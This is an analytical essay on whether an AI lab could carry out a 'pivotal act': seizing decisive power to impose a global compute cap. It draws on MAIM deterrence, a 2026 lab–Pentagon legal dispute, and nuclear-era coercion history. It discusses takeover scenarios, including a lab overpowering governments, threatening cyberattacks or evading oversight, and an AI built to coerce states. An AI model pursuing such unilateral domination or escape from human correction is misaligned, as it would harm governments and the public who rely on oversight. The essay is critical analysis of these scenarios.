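MAIM depends on states noticing a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. If only one side has both, it can stop its rival's project and continue its own.

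States would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and it is doubtful that sabotage could prevent progress. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but AI systems improve gradually, and a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a new model within a day. A state that attacked at every suspicious sign would repeatedly hit commercial services, but it could act too late if it waited for certainty. A compute cap would be a clearer red line than "a bid for dominance", but falling compute requirements would make it outdated for this purpose too.

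Sabotage could also escalate. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better surveillance and stronger defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He thinks Chicken is a better comparison than the stable deterrence of the Cold War, because either side could cause a disaster by accident or miscalculation while trying to frighten the other.

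Wildeford is also sceptical of the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In their September 2025 reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja still expect threatened states to turn to sabotage, but argue that the right measures could channel this impulse into a stable system of deterrence. Their claim about states' motives is convincing, and MIRI also accepts it, saying that MAIM "correctly frames the strategic dynamic". But the stabilising measures need inspections and clear thresholds, which critics think states will struggle to agree on.

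These objections don't make the lab much safer. Rivals that can't see what it is doing may miss its project, but they may also attack over a false alarm. If they can't stop the lab quietly, they may use more violent means.

A threatened state might not target the lab at all. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that China has rational grounds to fear the American lead in AI. He notes that in May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a 12-to-24-month lead in frontier capabilities. He thinks China's most obvious response would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of the chipmaker TSMC. It might do so without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist.

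Ferguson's evidence that China is considering this is mostly indirect. He cites an article by China's head of state security, which called for research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for national assets, not for an attack. He also compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That period shows that even a dramatic lead need not cause a war. The Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb, and Ferguson says the Truman administration showed striking self-restraint. But a lab that planned to stop every competitor would deny them the chance to catch up, which the Soviet Union had.

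### What the intention alone does

States might respond this way when a lab is close to having the power it wants, but Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that merely planning to shut down other AI projects by force would do harm years earlier.

He expects the damage to begin with recruitment. The lab would need people who were willing to take, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. That hostility would make it hard for the lab to cooperate with other organisations. As the lab grew, its staff would know each other less well, and new employees who questioned the plan might seem disloyal. If the lab gained a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves, and might act rashly.

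Employees change jobs and talk, so the lab's competitors would also learn that it was prepared to invade their property. They might fear for their physical safety as well as their hardware, since an attack on a data centre could go wrong and hurt people. They would then have a strong reason to build powerful AI first and to spend less time on safety. Critch thinks even jokes about destroying chip factories could frighten people, because outsiders cannot tell who is serious, and he says he has met at least a dozen people who were.

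Critch's claims are predictions. He wrote in 2022 that none of the successful labs seemed to hold this philosophy, so he had no example of a large lab that had tried it. Secret military projects do manage to recruit loyal staff, which casts some doubt on his claim about internal distrust. His argument about racing is stronger because it assumes only that competitors believe the first lab to succeed will destroy their work.

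Some defenders of pivotal acts suggest, as a compromise, that nobody should set up a lab to carry one out, but that a responsible team that unexpectedly found itself able to do so should go ahead. They think well-meaning teams would not have to race each other, because each would be content for another to succeed. That requires the teams to agree on who is well-meaning, and it is hard to imagine the American and Chinese governments agreeing about each other's labs. If this compromise became widely known, governments would also have to treat every leading lab as a possible threat.

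Wentworth replied to Critch that showing the bad effects of such intentions does not settle which route is more likely to work. He is right that a plan with serious drawbacks can still be better than the alternatives, but several of the drawbacks Critch describes also make the plan less likely to succeed. A lab with poor staff relations will find alignment harder, and one that frightens its competitors and governments will have less time before someone intervenes.

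### Whether a promise of limited use could be credible

The lab might try to prove it was sincere. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that much better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. This would help with private information, but it would not solve the commitment problem, which arises even when everyone knows everyone else's motives. A director could pass the test today and change their mind once the lab was dominant, or someone else could replace them.

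A lab that kept its project secret would not need to make a promise, as long as nobody found out. But Monteiro's research suggests that secrecy would also remove the condition under which peace is most likely, because other states would have to act on suspicion. In the worked example, suppose that a state expects a settlement worth 0.6 if the lab's project is harmless and 0.15 if it is not. Fighting now is worth 0.5, so the state would attack if it put the chance that the lab was about to become dominant above about 22 per cent. Secrecy could easily raise suspicion that high, even if the project were harmless. The lab would also have to end its secrecy once it announced the cap.

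A lab that acted very fast might give states no time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, they could fit a decade of progress into a year. Intelligence services would have little time to understand what was happening. But governments that expected this would have a reason to intervene earlier, on weaker evidence. In Fearon's analysis of surprise attacks, if striking first raises each side's chance of winning by more than the combined losses from fighting, no peaceful arrangement can last without an outside enforcer, because one side will always do better by attacking. He doubts that this often causes war by itself, but it leaves less room to settle other disputes. Moving this fast would also mean the lab had to use its AI before it had finished testing it.

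Sharing control is more promising because it changes what the lab can do. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its own strength or transfer some of it to others if this prevents an attack. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches for AI projects, which would let several states halt a system. If a foreign government had a working switch, its chance of resisting the lab could stay above the 0.4 needed for peace in the example.

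However, a state with that power could also veto the cap, so the lab would need its agreement and could no longer act unilaterally. Sharing control with only one government would leave the rest as exposed as before. Sharing it with all the major powers would first require the kind of agreement among them that the pivotal act was supposed to make unnecessary.

The remaining possibility is to build the limit into the AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests a superintelligent system that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would be a strong safeguard against domination, but the system would presumably also refuse to force a compute cap on other countries. The lab would need an AI that was willing to overpower any government, but only to enforce limits on training runs. The AI would have to decide, for example, whether it could remove a president who had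 ordered a forbidden training run.

Other governments would then have to verify this limit. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI inspectors that could examine the code and commands at a data centre and, to protect secrets, report only whether it complied with the rules. They call the idea speculative. Even a perfect inspection would cover only that site. The lab might have another copy of the AI elsewhere or retrain the AI after the inspectors left.

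A limit that the lab cannot remove also conflicts with keeping the AI under human control. Developers want to be able to correct a powerful system in case they designed it wrong. But developers who can change the AI's goals can also remove the limit, so other states would again have to rely on their promise not to. If nobody can change the goals, an error in how the AI interprets the limit could become permanent. A lock that required several governments to approve any change would avoid both problems, but it is another form of shared control. The governments would also need to inspect and install it before the lab gained its advantage, while they could still stop the project if the lock did not work.

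## What governments can already do to an AI lab

A lab that wanted to impose a compute cap would first have to build and test an AI that could enforce it. During that time, its own government could stop the lab by ordinary legal means, while a foreign state might have to consider a preventive attack.

### Powers over a company

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) list ways states can weaken AI firms, including fines, antitrust cases, compulsory audits and limits on access to chips, cloud services and power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places government controls on a scale from reporting rules to seizure. The American government has already used or threatened several of these measures.

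| Power | What a government can do with it | Use on American AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying from a lab and keep its products out of government contracts | The Department of War excluded Anthropic in 2026 |
| Emergency production powers | Demand information, or order a company to supply something | President Biden required reports in 2023; the Trump administration threatened to compel Anthropic in 2026 |
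| Export and release controls | Block access to a model or delay its launch | The Trump administration restricted Claude Fable 5 in 2026 |
| Security classification | Keep findings about a model secret and limit who may work on it | A 2026 executive order provides for classified testing before release |
| Criminal law | Search premises and prosecute staff | President Trump threatened Anthropic with "criminal consequences" |
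| Seizure or nationalisation | Take over a company's assets or shares | No takeover so far |

The emergency powers come from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Biden's executive order used it to make developers report safety tests and large clusters of chips. The threat against Anthropic went much further, because the government would have forced the company to supply its AI on terms it had rejected.

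A president probably cannot seize a lab by executive order alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could authorise a takeover of AI labs, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization". The Cairo Review predicts that lesser controls will come first, since a takeover would start long disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property. It expects the labs to stay private but come to resemble defence contractors, with security clearances, compulsory reporting and government priority in a crisis. The government could also buy shares in the labs. Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading ones, and his administration already owns a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

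China's government has less need to seize an AI lab because it can already steer labs by registering models, allocating compute and giving companies informal guidance through party channels. According to The Cairo Review, a takeover could make a Chinese lab less worth controlling by driving away its researchers and slowing its work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its procurement powers against Anthropic. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated them as undisputed.

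American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

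In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

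Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from the government and from military contractors, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

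Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that already relied on it, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies blocked Claude the same day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

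Anthropic told the court that these measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut this, but it did retreat from Hegseth's broadest claim. The Justice Department said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

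The government also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, and the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it.

### What the courts decided

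Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California in March, Lin blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the Department's supply of AI during a war.

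Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The government's main fear had been that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company has no access to a model after delivering it. Lin made her block on the measures permanent, but confirmed that the Department could buy AI from whomever it liked.

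A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The majority also held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly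 and honestly enforced its restrictions.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects to the majority's reading because the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

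For now, the Department may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's order still blocks the wider bans.

### Whether a lab can hold its government to a narrow rule

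Anthropic asked for much less than a compute cap. It wanted to prevent two uses of its own product, and it was prepared to lose the Department as a customer. It kept both restrictions, and one court overturned the harshest penalties. But the Department did not accept them, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break between the Department and Anthropic. A compute cap would require the government to give up large training runs altogether, whichever company supplied its AI.

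The D.C. Circuit's reading would also be a problem for a lab that built limits into its AI to reassure other states. The Department could treat those limits as a supply chain risk if they stopped the AI from doing something the Department considered necessary and permitted by contract, even if the lab had been open about them.

The dispute is an imperfect test. The government was defending its control over military operations, and it might object less to a rule that also bound China. Claude was also far from giving Anthropic a decisive strategic advantage. But a lab planning a pivotal act would have less protection in court than Anthropic had. Lin ruled for a company that had legally criticised the government, whereas free speech would not protect a lab that was preparing to sabotage its competitors' data centres.

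### Who restricted the new models

Anthropic imposed the first restriction on Mythos voluntarily. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive cyber security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It briefed senior officials beforehand, but nothing in Lin's account suggests that they ordered it to restrict the model.

The government became more directly involved over the following months. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that it stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 series of models. He thinks the administration had no legal authority for such requests. The companies complied because they feared something worse and were increasingly worried about their own models.

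Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public, in June. The government then restricted access to it through what Leicht describes as sweeping export controls that took the model off the market. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by The Cairo Review that the government believed it knew of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. The government gave no specifics, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The warning reportedly came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. The administration accepted the release after long negotiations, in which Anthropic had to demonstrate the filters that make Fable refuse dangerous requests.

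Both accounts attribute the Fable restriction to the government, but they are commentaries, and The Cairo Review relies partly on press reports. It describes a decision that officials and companies improvised together, with the suspected involvement of the Commerce Department and the NSA. It remains unclear who had the authority to make that decision. A lab could therefore lose its main product for weeks without knowing which official to persuade or which order to challenge.

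An executive order in June made the arrangement more regular. It invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, but does not require a licence to release one. Leicht expects the order's voluntary nature to mean little in practice, because once the NSA has early access to a model, it can delay the release by taking longer over its tests.

A lab's warnings about AI can also strengthen the case for controlling the lab. The Cairo Review argues that a developer who calls a model too dangerous for general release has already accepted the main premise of state control. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-allied think tank supported the Department in the D.C. Circuit case by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier AI. A lab campaigning for a compute cap would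 have to make such statements constantly.

### What labs can threaten or withhold

Labs have some leverage because they can refuse to work for the government. The Department of War's six-month phase-out of Claude suggests that replacing it would take time. But refusing works only before a model is delivered, because the Department could keep using an old version while it looked for another supplier. Refusing also gives a lab much less leverage if other labs are willing to sell.

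A government can occupy a lab's building, but it cannot easily replace the researchers' expertise or make them do their best work, and many could resign. This is a good reason not to nationalise a lab that the government wants to use, but it offers little protection if the government only wants the lab to stop.

Labs also matter to the economy. Singh and Reuel note that some technology companies are worth more than the annual output of many small countries and can threaten to move elsewhere if regulation becomes too strict. Leicht thinks the American government has come to depend on frontier labs for its strategic lead and for rising share prices. The labs depend on the government for permits, power and access to chips. Because each side can hurt the other, both have reason to compromise on ordinary regulation. But a government that saw the lab as a rival for control of the country would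 probably accept a fall in the stock market.

The most worrying form of leverage is cyber capability. Leicht describes Anthropic's best systems as weapons that could undermine critical infrastructure. A lab that threatened to use them against its own government would be committing a serious crime while still working in buildings that the police could enter. Reports about the NSA and Mythos suggest that the government may also have the same model. A cyberattack might delay a raid, but it would not give the lab a safe place to build what it needed next.

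### Whether a small state could shelter a lab

A lab might try to escape these powers by finding a friendlier government. One participant in an online discussion of pivotal acts found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than to imagine the owners of a large lab or a major government knowingly agreeing to such an act.

Another participant doubted that Singapore would be enough, because major governments would be tempted to seize the AI and the team that ran it. They also expected Singapore to face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure once the lab had destroyed other people's property without their consent. Someone replied that few would want to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object in the world.

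That reply assumes the lab already has the power it went to Singapore to develop. Before then, it would have to move its researchers and obtain a very large number of chips, and the American government could block exports of both chips and models. Singapore would have little reason to defy Washington for a company that had nothing to offer yet. Technology made up 17.7 per cent of Singapore's economy in 2024, according to Singh and Reuel, who think this dependence could give AI firms power over the country's regulations. The same dependence would also make Singapore vulnerable to sanctions on its technology industry.

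A small state could still help a lab avoid a particular law, but protecting the lab from a determined great power would require an ally with its own nuclear deterrent. The lab would then depend on that ally instead.

### Whether a government would act in time

Governments might still fail to use their powers. Singh and Reuel point out that AI often develops faster than regulation, and that developers of closed models can hide how they built them. The Cairo Review says officials might learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability. The American government withdrew an earlier version of the June order in May, then reissued it in a slightly different form. This indecision does not suggest that it could quickly design a new system of control.

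The government moved much faster when it only wanted to stop something. The ban on Anthropic came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and some agencies complied within hours. That haste contributed to the government's defeat in California, but Lin's first order came about a month after the ban. A secret project might not survive a month without electricity, even if a court later ruled the cutoff illegal.

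Leicht expects governments to succeed in controlling AI, unlike earlier rulers who faced the printing press, because today's states are stronger and AI depends on large, expensive infrastructure. He acknowledges that modern states have sometimes failed, as when they tried to restrict encryption. But encryption is harder to restrict than a frontier lab, because anyone can copy the software without needing a data centre.

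The greatest weakness in the present controls is that most apply only when a lab wants to sell or release something. A lab preparing a pivotal act could keep its best model to itself, and the June order would not require it to tell anyone. The government would then have to rely on informants, intelligence agencies or the lab's suppliers. Amazon reportedly warned about Fable 5, so a supplier may speak up, although that model was already on the market. Secrecy would help the lab most if AI research sped up as much as Hendrycks and colleagues consider possible, but any equipment the lab then had to build would be harder to hide.

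## How often superior force has changed other states' policies

If one actor ended up with far more force than anyone else, whether a lab that escaped its government's attention or a government that took over the project, it would still have to make other states obey the compute cap. No lab has tried this, but powerful states have often tried to change other states' policies, and their record gives a rough idea of the odds of success.

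### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It wanted no other country to build them, a goal about as narrow as a compute cap.

In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations agency to control atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee's advisers thought inspections would not be enough. The agency would therefore own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. It would spread its reactors among several countries so no state would be left far behind if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

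Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the United Nations, made it harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its research and uranium while the United States could still withdraw.

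The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would remain. On 31 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

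### Why the Soviet Union refused

In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and the American monopoly gave him a reason to continue it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

The plan itself was also dangerous for the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have learned where its atomic facilities were, making them easier to bomb. A Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, expected any international agency to be American in practice. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators argued that the talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries. A state that accepted a lab's compute cap would likewise have to show its data centres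 to a stronger party that could attack them.

In November 1946, after American criticism that the Soviet proposals left out international control, Stalin let his foreign minister add permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. This concession followed criticism rather than a military threat, and it changed the Soviet negotiating position without slowing the bomb programme.

James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union, but he adopted a more cooperative plan in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, since the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, the Americans too were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

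### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

Some Americans wanted to impose the rule by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly proposed that the United States threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy or a world government, which Perkins (1994) distinguishes from a call for immediate war. Russell's plan is close to a pivotal act because it would have used a temporary lead to impose a permanent rule.

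Several generals also favoured preventive war, but Gentile writes that American leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a national ideal. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. An attack would probably have started a general war in which the Soviets occupied much of Europe for at least a year and millions died.

Using the American atomic monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union might not have worked either. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and had trouble assembling and delivering them. Its planners did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilisation.

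American officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One war plan assumed that the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

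Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly had ended. Time's *Background For War* (1950) gave the main argument for it, that American superiority would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war. It estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. It also expected a surprise attack to be "morally corrosive" at home and to make a stable international order harder to build. It acknowledged that the United States was not prepared even to use its atomic superiority as a threat to obtain an agreement with the Soviet Union.

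### What the monopoly can show about AI

The United States never had a decisive strategic advantage during its nuclear monopoly. It could destroy cities with a few dozen bombs, but it could not use them to find hidden laboratories, occupy a continent or stop an army from occupying one. An AI system that could do all of this would put its owner in a much stronger position than Truman's. The nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about whether a decisive strategic advantage could be used to enforce a compute cap.

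Other differences make an agreement on AI harder in some ways and easier in others. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies are developing AI for a large civilian market, which makes a ban more expensive. Nuclear tests are also easier to verify from outside than AI development. But the great powers of the 1940s knew less about each other than today's do, and their economic systems were incompatible. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

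The American nuclear monopoly is better evidence about how the holder of a lead behaves. The government misjudged how long its lead would last, lacked the military intelligence to use it, and hesitated until it was gone. A lab with better technology could avoid the intelligence problem, but it would still have to decide when to act without knowing how close its rivals were. NSC 68 predicted that the public would find a surprise attack repugnant, and the lab's staff might feel the same way.

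### How often military threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) covers a larger sample of 210 cases in which a state explicitly demanded a material change and threatened military force if the target refused. It excludes threats made during a war and demands to refrain from something the target had not yet done. Both sides had to be states, so no case involves a company making a threat.

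Targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent, though this count can include targets that complied after the challenger had used some force. A challenger whose threat fails can still win militarily. Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition later drove its army out. Winning a war like that would not be enough to maintain a compute cap, because the defeated country would have to keep obeying it.

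Stronger challengers did worse than weaker ones.

| Type of threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| No such display | 48 | 12.5% |

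Only six threats by nuclear states against states without nuclear weapons succeeded. Sechser thinks just one of them, the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis, plausibly involved the possibility of nuclear use. The others include American threats against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s.

A compute cap would be harder to obtain than most of these demands because it needs several strong states to comply at once. Major powers threatened other major powers in only 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target. If two major powers each had a 41.4 per cent chance of complying, and their decisions were independent, both would comply 17 per cent of the time. At the 18.2 per cent rate, both would comply about 3 per cent of the time. Their decisions would not be independent, since each would watch the other, but one major power's refusal could be enough to defeat the cap.

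Researchers give several explanations for why compellence is difficult. A target that gives in may invite further demands, and giving up something it already has can be humiliating. If the target does nothing, the challenger must act first, which makes its threat less believable. Sechser argues elsewhere that a very powerful challenger gives the target more reason to fear further demands. A dominant lab would face a similar commitment problem.

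### The disagreement about nuclear threats

Some researchers expect nuclear weapons to greatly help a state change other states' policies. They reason, as *Standoffs* explains, that few issues short of national survival are worth suffering a nuclear attack, so a leader facing a nuclear power should be more willing to give in, even if that power never mentions its weapons.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2013) tested this on the same collection of threats with a stricter standard of success. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and other states about 32 per cent. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Matthew Kroenig, 2013) reached a different conclusion. It examined crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and counted a win when a state achieved its basic goals. The side with the larger arsenal won 54 per cent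 of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the other side.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a state can win a crisis by stopping its opponent from doing something new, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change. Their result is more relevant to imposing a compute cap, and Kroenig's to a confrontation between the United States and China. However, Kroenig's result comes from a small number of crises, several between the same two countries.

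Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent. They expect that being able to inflict much more nuclear damage than the opponent helps when the two sides had not taken their nuclear capabilities into account before the crisis began. A lab that revealed an unexpected weapon might be in this position, but only the first time.

### Why the success rates are misleading

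States choose when to make threats, which makes these rates hard to interpret. A strong state often gets what it wants without an explicit threat because its neighbours know what would happen if they refused. The data omit these easy successes, as well as cases in which a state makes no threat because it is certain of refusal. The remaining cases are mostly disputes in which the outcome was uncertain or one side had misjudged the other.

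Invented figures show how this can make strength look like a disadvantage.

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Opponent gives way before any threat | 60 | 0 |
| Threats made | 30 | 10 |
| Threats that succeed | 9 | 6 |
| Success rate of threats | 30% | 60% |
| Disputes in which it gets its way | 69 | 6 |

The weak state has the better success rate because it drops 90 disputes and makes threats only in its ten most promising ones, while the strong state wins its easiest disputes without a threat. Similar selection could explain why Sechser's stronger challengers did worse, and he presents his comparisons as simple associations, not proof of a cause. Selection also makes the effect of displaying force uncertain, because states may mobilise mainly when they are serious.

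Because of selection, it would be wrong to conclude that power does not help. But selection gives less reason to expect a cap to succeed. The states that would quietly give way to a dominant power are probably not the ones the cap most needs to bind, and those that had already refused would be hard to move, like the targets in the data.

### Economic sanctions

Coercion can also be economic. The standard collection of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They score each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target's policy changed and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores. They count a product of 9 or more as a success. The 1990 edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases, or about 35 per cent.

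In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all the cases. He found that force had settled 18 of the other 35. In eight there was no evidence that the target had conceded, six were not really sanctions cases, and three were unclear. Most of the gap between 35 and 4 per cent comes from how much credit sanctions deserve when a government also uses or threatens force. A coalition that planned to use both might care less about this distinction, but it could not rely on 35 per cent as the success rate for sanctions alone.

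The size of the demand matters too. In the 2007 edition's 204 cases, sanctions succeeded about half the time when they aimed at modest policy changes, and about 30 per cent of the time when they aimed at major ones or at weakening a country's military. A government that considers AI essential to its security would see a compute cap as a major demand, even though the cap covers only one activity.

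### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state can also destroy a technology without its owner's consent. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. For years many people regarded the raid as a model of successful prevention, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium after the raid.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the reactor was not well suited to making weapons and that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. The raid removed one possible route to a bomb, and nobody knows what Iraq would have done otherwise. But defeat in a war and the years of intrusive inspections that followed ended the programme.

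In June 2025, Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. A preliminary American intelligence assessment estimated that the damage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in early July that the delay was one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could start enriching uranium again within months. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which left the attackers much less able to see what remained. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

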